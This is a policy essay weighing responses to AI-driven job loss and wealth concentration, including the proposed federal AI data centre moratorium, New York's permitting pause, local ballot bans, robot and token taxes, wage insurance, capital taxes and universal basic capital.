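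Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, arguing that as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier as income shifts to capital. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work and new businesses, and those incentives will matter less once machines do the work. People also tend to think inherited wealth is less fair than high pay. But both arguments concern full automation. For the next decade or so, the record on trade is a better guide, and it supports the critics.

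### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose to halt AI data centre construction until Congress has dealt with the harms. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts, a tenth the size of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, if they have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Companies could keep running their existing data centres but could not upgrade them, finish those under construction or build new ones.

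The halt would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers benefit from the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

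These laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, and the bill sets no end date. The halt is therefore partly leverage to get the redistribution that critics fear will never come. This answers the objection that the gains should be shared rather than stopped, because companies eager to build would have a reason to support sharing them.

The bill's leverage is limited. No law can prevent all job displacement, so Congress would have to decide how much prevention was enough. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

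Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders do not yet have the votes to pass their moratorium on AI data centres. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but President Trump could veto the bill. He has praised data centres even though 71 percent of Americans oppose having them built in their area, according to Cohen's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (2026).

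### New York's pause and the November ballot measures

States and towns have gone further than Congress. On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on data centres, which stops state environmental permits for one year for those that use 50 megawatts or more. Projects that already have permits are exempt (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Linklaters (2026) reports that companies had asked to connect data centres needing nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid, or about 60 of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses.

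The order is not a blanket ban, according to another law firm's guide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Regulators have until 12 February 2027 to propose how the grid should handle very large users. In June the legislature passed a stricter bill, which would halt permits for sites above 20 megawatts for one year (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). In early December that bill was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support (Tom's Hardware, *New York enacts one-year data center ban*).

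Voters were more united than legislators. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures on the November ballot, and voters chose to restrict or ban data centres in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where five communities approved outright bans and four banned sites above 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin measure requires a local vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, gives a slightly different count, with 46 of 47 restrictions passing.

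Such votes show how unpopular data centres are, but they are weak evidence of how much the country should invest. Most places have no ban, so a company that cannot build in one Ohio town can try another county or state. Local bans therefore mainly change where companies build, though they could slow the boom if enough places adopt them.

### Jobs and wealth compared with other reasons

Most of the local opposition to data centers is about concerns such as utility costs and pollution rather than jobs or inequality. Hochul said progress should not bring higher utility bills, less water or more noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of the AI buildout among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026) interpreted the results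 as anger about utility costs and pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

In WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, Sanders said opponents across the political spectrum were also asking whether their children would have jobs, and why they should help companies that belong to the richest people in the world. Both accounts of the opposition could be true, since a person can object to a data centre's noise and to its billionaire owners. But someone who voted against a data centre because of its water use has not endorsed a limit on AI investment in general.

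Each of these worries has a more direct remedy than a national halt. Regulators can charge data centres for the power lines and plants they need, so that other customers do not pay for them. Cities can charge for water or require cooling systems that use less. Neither policy would prevent job loss, because a data centre that met both conditions could still displace the same number of clerks.

A halt addresses safety concerns better than economic ones, because developers need huge amounts of computing to train more capable models. Safety was also Sanders's main theme in a Senate speech after the elections. Giella reports that he called AI a national emergency and warned that it could escape human control. If a halt lowered the risk of a catastrophe, it could be worthwhile even if it did nothing for wages. That argument needs its own evidence, though, because the economic harms don't show that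 a halt would make a catastrophe less likely.

### What a halt would do to owners and prices

A halt would make existing data centres scarcer and could therefore enrich their owners. Suppose customers would use 50 percent more computing at today's price, but nobody can build any. The price then rises by a factor of

1.5^(1/ε),

where ε measures how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. If a 1 percent price rise lowers use by 1 percent (ε = 1), the price goes up by half. If it lowers use by only 0.5 percent, the price more than doubles. New York City did something similar when it limited the number of taxi licences, which sold for more than $1 million each by 2014.

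A hyperscaler with $30 billion of data-centre revenue and $10 billion of costs makes a profit of $20 billion. If prices rise by half, its profit rises to $35 billion. It therefore gains from the halt unless it loses more than $15 billion a year in profits it expected from new data centres. Nvidia would do much worse, because its sales depend on new construction. Start-ups that rent their computing would also do much worse, which could leave the AI industry more concentrated. Share prices would probably fall overall at first, since investors have paid for years of growth, so the top 1 percent's share of wealth would fall too.

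A government that limits building could collect the extra profits that scarcity creates. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Thomas Larsen and others to cap the total production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to all citizens. If a permit lets a company earn an extra $500 million, competing companies should bid up to nearly that much for it. The Sanders bill contains no auction, so existing owners would keep the extra profits for as long as the halt lasted.

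A halt to data centre construction might protect workers less than they hope. Existing data centres would go on running models that can already do much office work, and better algorithms would let the same chips do more. At the threefold yearly improvement that Carollo and colleagues cite, a data centre could do nine times as much work after two years with the same chips. This rate may not last, and the bill's ban on upgrades could shrink capacity if it covers replacing worn-out chips. Even so, a halt would slow job displacement less than it slows construction.

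### The risk of recession

A sudden halt would also eliminate jobs directly. If between a third and 60 percent of this year's $600 billion of AI investment is spent on imports, a halt would remove $240 billion to $400 billion of demand for American goods and work, or about 0.7 to 1.2 percent of GDP. The economy normally grows by more than that in a year, but a recession would become much more likely if share prices also collapsed and shareholders cut their spending.

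*Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that when a podcast host put the risk to Sanders, he said of the companies, "Maybe they should have thought about that." He said they had invested heavily in a technology that their own leaders call dangerous, and added, "Reap what you sow." His answer blames the companies, but the first people to lose their jobs would be electricians and builders, who did not decide to invest the money.

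Sanders's answer is easier to defend on grounds of safety, since even a bad recession would do far less harm than a catastrophe. To defend the halt as a way to protect jobs, he would need to estimate how many office jobs it would save, and he did not. If Krugman is right about crowding out, a halt should lower interest rates and revive housing construction. But builders need time to find land and get permits, so a gradual limit would do less damage than a sudden halt, which would cause layoffs before the new jobs appeared.

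### Investment abroad

Ricardo's warning that capital would go abroad could apply to data centres, which can serve customers thousands of miles away. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are already building them in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, attracted by oil rather than labour.

An American insurer could then replace its clerks with AI that runs in Abu Dhabi. The clerks would still lose their jobs, and the construction work and some of the tax revenue would go abroad. The owners might stay the same, because Americans can own foreign data centres.

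The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban would make it harder for American companies to relocate, but other countries already have data centres, and China makes its own AI chips. The bill also does not stop American firms from buying AI services from abroad. If the American halt lasted, foreign developers would have time to catch up. An agreement among the main AI countries would work much better, but a country that stayed out could attract the investment the others had given up.

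### Ending tax breaks for data centres

The mildest way to limit building is to stop subsidising it. Many states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. The 200-megawatt campus contains about $5.6 billion of chips, servers and networks, so a state that waives an 8 percent tax gives up $448 million. That is nearly $4.5 million for each of the campus's 100 permanent jobs, and the state gives up more whenever the company replaces its chips.

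Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that Hochul wants to repeal New York's exemption, and that Arizona has stopped granting new ones for three years. If one state acts alone, companies may go to a neighbour that still offers the exemption, which would help neither state's workers much. States could avoid this by acting together, or Congress could penalise such deals. Exempting business equipment in general is also defensible, because taxing both a server and the service it provides taxes the same thing twice. The case for ending the exemption is strongest where data centres are taxed more lightly than factories.

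Federal law also lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. With a 21 percent tax rate and a 6 percent interest rate, deducting $100 of chips at once instead of in five equal yearly parts is worth about $2.25. Rental homes and offices do not qualify, so the rule favours investment in equipment, as Krugman complains. Removing it for data centres would target crowding out. But this would raise equipment costs by about 2 percent, which would hardly stop a company that expects AI to transform its business, and it would do nothing for people who later lose their jobs to AI.

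### Taxes on robots and AI use

A robot tax charges firms for machines that replace people. A token tax charges for each token of text a language model processes. Either tax makes replacing a worker more expensive, and the government can give the revenue to people who lose out.

Such taxes are most useful against so-so automation, because a modest tax would save jobs mainly where automation saves little money. In the earlier example, a clerk processes an insurance claim for $3, one program does it for $2.70 and a better one for 30 cents. A tax of 40 cents per claim raises the first program's cost to $3.10, so the clerk keeps the work and the economy gives up a saving of only 30 cents. The better program costs 70 cents after tax, so the firm still uses it and the government collects 40 cents.

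In practice, a token tax would also fall on AI use that makes people's work more valuable rather than replacing them, such as a nurse using AI to make a better diagnosis. If the price of tokens drops by 90 percent, a 10 percent tax raises a tenth as much from the same use, while a fixed charge per token could eventually exceed the price of the token. Firms that run open-weight models on their own computers could avoid the tax unless inspectors checked those computers.

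Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in a 2022 paper, *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, that the best robot tax is temporary. In their model, the tax helps while some workers are too old to change occupations, and it should fall to zero once those workers have retired. Growiec and colleagues likewise expect a token tax to reduce inequality for a while, possibly by more than a general capital tax would, because so few people own AI companies.

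### Wage insurance

Wage insurance comes closest to the economists' rule, because it pays people who have lost income. If a clerk who earned $60,000 finds a new job at $40,000, insurance that covers half the difference pays her $10,000 a year for a limited time. Covering a million such workers would cost $10 billion a year, less than 2 percent of this year's AI investment.

The United States once offered wage insurance to older workers who had lost their jobs to trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that workers who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total. A worker who knows that insurance will top up her pay has less reason to hold out for a job like her old one. However, the program was small, and the result might not hold if AI displaced millions of people at once and they all competed for similar jobs.

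Wage insurance also misses the group that has done worst in the payroll data. A graduate who never got a first job in an exposed occupation has no previous wage to insure. It also wouldn't help if crowding out lowered everybody's pay by 2 percent, since nobody could point to a job they lost. It wouldn't address Krugman's fear of oligarchy either, because it leaves ownership unchanged.

### The dispute over capital taxes

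Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. It has to be global because investors can make new investments abroad even when they cannot move old machines. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all future returns into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other in around a decade. At 100 percent, which might be possible under full automation, this takes less than a year. Fast depreciation also speeds up the shift, since owners can replace worn-out chips with new ones abroad.

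They admit that the tax would discourage saving, and that this would do more harm under full automation than it does now, because growth would then depend on accumulating capital. They accept this harm because they see no other way to stop extreme inequality. To limit it, they would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had not managed to spend before they died, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less. Land is also attractive to tax because it cannot move or shrink, but natural resources, including land, earn at most about 5 percent of income, so taxing them could not pay for redistribution on this scale.

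Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax as long as people still have jobs. Savers would still want the same return after tax, so they would save less, and capital would become scarcer until its pre-tax return rose enough to offset the tax. Workers would then have fewer machines, and their wages would fall. A global agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less.

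The size of this effect depends on how savers respond. In one example, capital receives 40 percent of income, loses 5 percent of its value a year and earns savers 4 percent a year after that loss. The government taxes this return at 50 percent and gives all the revenue to workers. If savers still require 4 percent after tax, the return before tax has to rise to 8 percent.

| Response of savers | Elasticity of substitution | Change in capital | Change in wages | Change in workers' total income |
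|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0% | 0% | +15% |
| Full | 1 | −46% | −22% | −6% |
| Full | 2 | −67% | −17% | −7% |

Albrecht is right that workers can lose even if they receive every dollar of the tax. He also says that they lose more when machines can easily replace them, which is true of their total income but not of their wages. At the higher elasticity of substitution, wages fall by less, but capital shrinks so much that the tax raises less money, and workers end up slightly worse off overall.

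Albrecht's conclusion depends on savers responding fully, which would take decades. In the first years after a tax increase, most of the capital already exists, so the top row is more accurate. In the model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, savings respond only partly even in the long run. A tax on profits from market power would also do less harm, because those profits exceed what a company needs to justify investing. Albrecht's case is therefore good against very high taxes on all capital, but weaker against moderate taxes or taxes on monopoly profits.

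The two sides also describe different periods. Under full automation there would be few wages left for a capital tax to lower, while Albrecht is concerned with the decades before that. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues summarise, suggest relying mainly on consumption taxes during the transition and taxing capital later. A steady consumption tax does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. It takes a larger share of poor people's incomes than of rich people's, so the government would need to return the money, for example as equal payments. Trammell and Patel agree that such a tax is efficient, but object that it would still let ownership become increasingly concentrated.

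A wealth tax deals with ownership directly. A yearly tax of 2 percent takes 40 percent of the return on an asset that earns 5 percent, and it applies to founders who have not sold shares that have risen in value. However, the largest fortunes in Zucman's worldwide figures grew by 7.5 percent a year, so a 2 percent tax would reduce that only to about 5.5 percent, still more than twice the growth of average wealth. Tax officials would also have to value private companies such as AI start-ups, whose owners have an incentive to undervalue them.

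### Public funds and universal basic capital

Governments could instead own part of the AI industry and give citizens the returns. A public fund could buy shares at the market price without taxing anyone directly. But if the government borrows at 5 percent to buy shares that return 5 percent, citizens gain nothing, and if AI shares crash, taxpayers bear the loss. Such a fund protects people mainly if AI companies become far more profitable than investors now expect.

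Universal basic capital goes further by giving everyone a claim on the income from capital. In one version that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies must pay a tax in their own shares to a public fund, which issues equal "supershares" to the population. To stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad, the government could base each company's contribution on its domestic sales.

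American households hold roughly $63 trillion of shares. If a fund received a tenth of those shares, it would hold about $18,500 for each of 340 million Americans. A 4 percent payout would give each person $740 a year, which would not replace a salary. But if AI tripled company profits at the expense of wages, the payout could rise to more than $2,000 without any new law. Universal basic capital would then be a form of insurance against a collapse in wages.

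People could not be allowed to sell their stakes, or those who needed cash would sell to the rich and ownership would become concentrated again. Investors might also invest less for fear that the government would later take another tenth. A government that depended on AI profits for its citizens' income could become reluctant to regulate the companies or break up a monopoly.

### Which policies would last

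Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model where production needs both physical capital and thinking, which can be done by people or AI software. Once AI can do all the thinking, companies can copy the software onto any available machine, so thinking is no longer scarce but chips and robots are. The share of income that goes to the owners of chips and robots then approaches 100 percent. The share that goes to AI software may rise sharply at first, but it eventually approaches zero.

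The table gives their long-run results compared with doing nothing. The effects go in the same direction whether AI automates only some essential tasks or all of them. In every row except the first, the government pays out the revenue as a basic income.

| Policy | Inequality in what people own | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
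| Auctioned permits for chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI use, such as a token tax | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Token taxes do badly because they tax the part of the industry that eventually earns almost nothing. Universal basic capital is the only policy here that changes who owns the machines, so it also best addresses worries about political power. A future government would find it harder to take shares from 340 million people than to let a basic income fall behind.

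The table shows the direction of each effect but not its size, which Growiec and colleagues did not estimate. They assumed that people stay in control of AI and that households save enough to keep the economy growing. Because of the saving assumption, their analysis does not address most of Albrecht's objection. Their ranking helps identify policies that could keep working under full automation, but it is a poor guide to the best policy for 2027, when most people will still live mainly on wages.

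### Steering AI towards helping workers

Acemoglu would rather change what companies build than compensate people afterwards. He argues that the same research effort could produce tools that replace a technician or tools that help her diagnose faults she could not find alone, and that American policy favours the first kind. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimated that taxes on labour were at least 25 percent, compared with about 5 percent on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts.

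Suppose a task costs $100 before tax when a person does it and $110 when a machine does. If taxes add $25 to the cost of the person and $5 to the cost of the machine, the firm will choose the machine, at $115 rather than $125, even though it uses more resources. Acemoglu and his coauthors calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent. Lower payroll taxes would therefore help workers without requiring officials to judge any technology.

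His other ideas do require such judgements. With David Autor and Simon Johnson, he has proposed public funding for AI that complements people, and a bigger say for workers in how employers use the technology. Officials would often find it hard to tell which projects deserve the money, because the same general model can help a lawyer draft contracts and replace her assistant. Public funding makes most sense for specific uses that companies neglect, such as training electricians or supporting teachers, where officials can test whether people do better work with the tool.

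Trammell and Patel think steering technology cannot permanently preserve the need for human labour, because the steering would have to become more and more extreme as machines improved. They are probably right if full automation comes. Steering could still be worthwhile before then, since it might keep wages up for decades, and workers who are still needed for production have more power to demand a share of the returns from AI.
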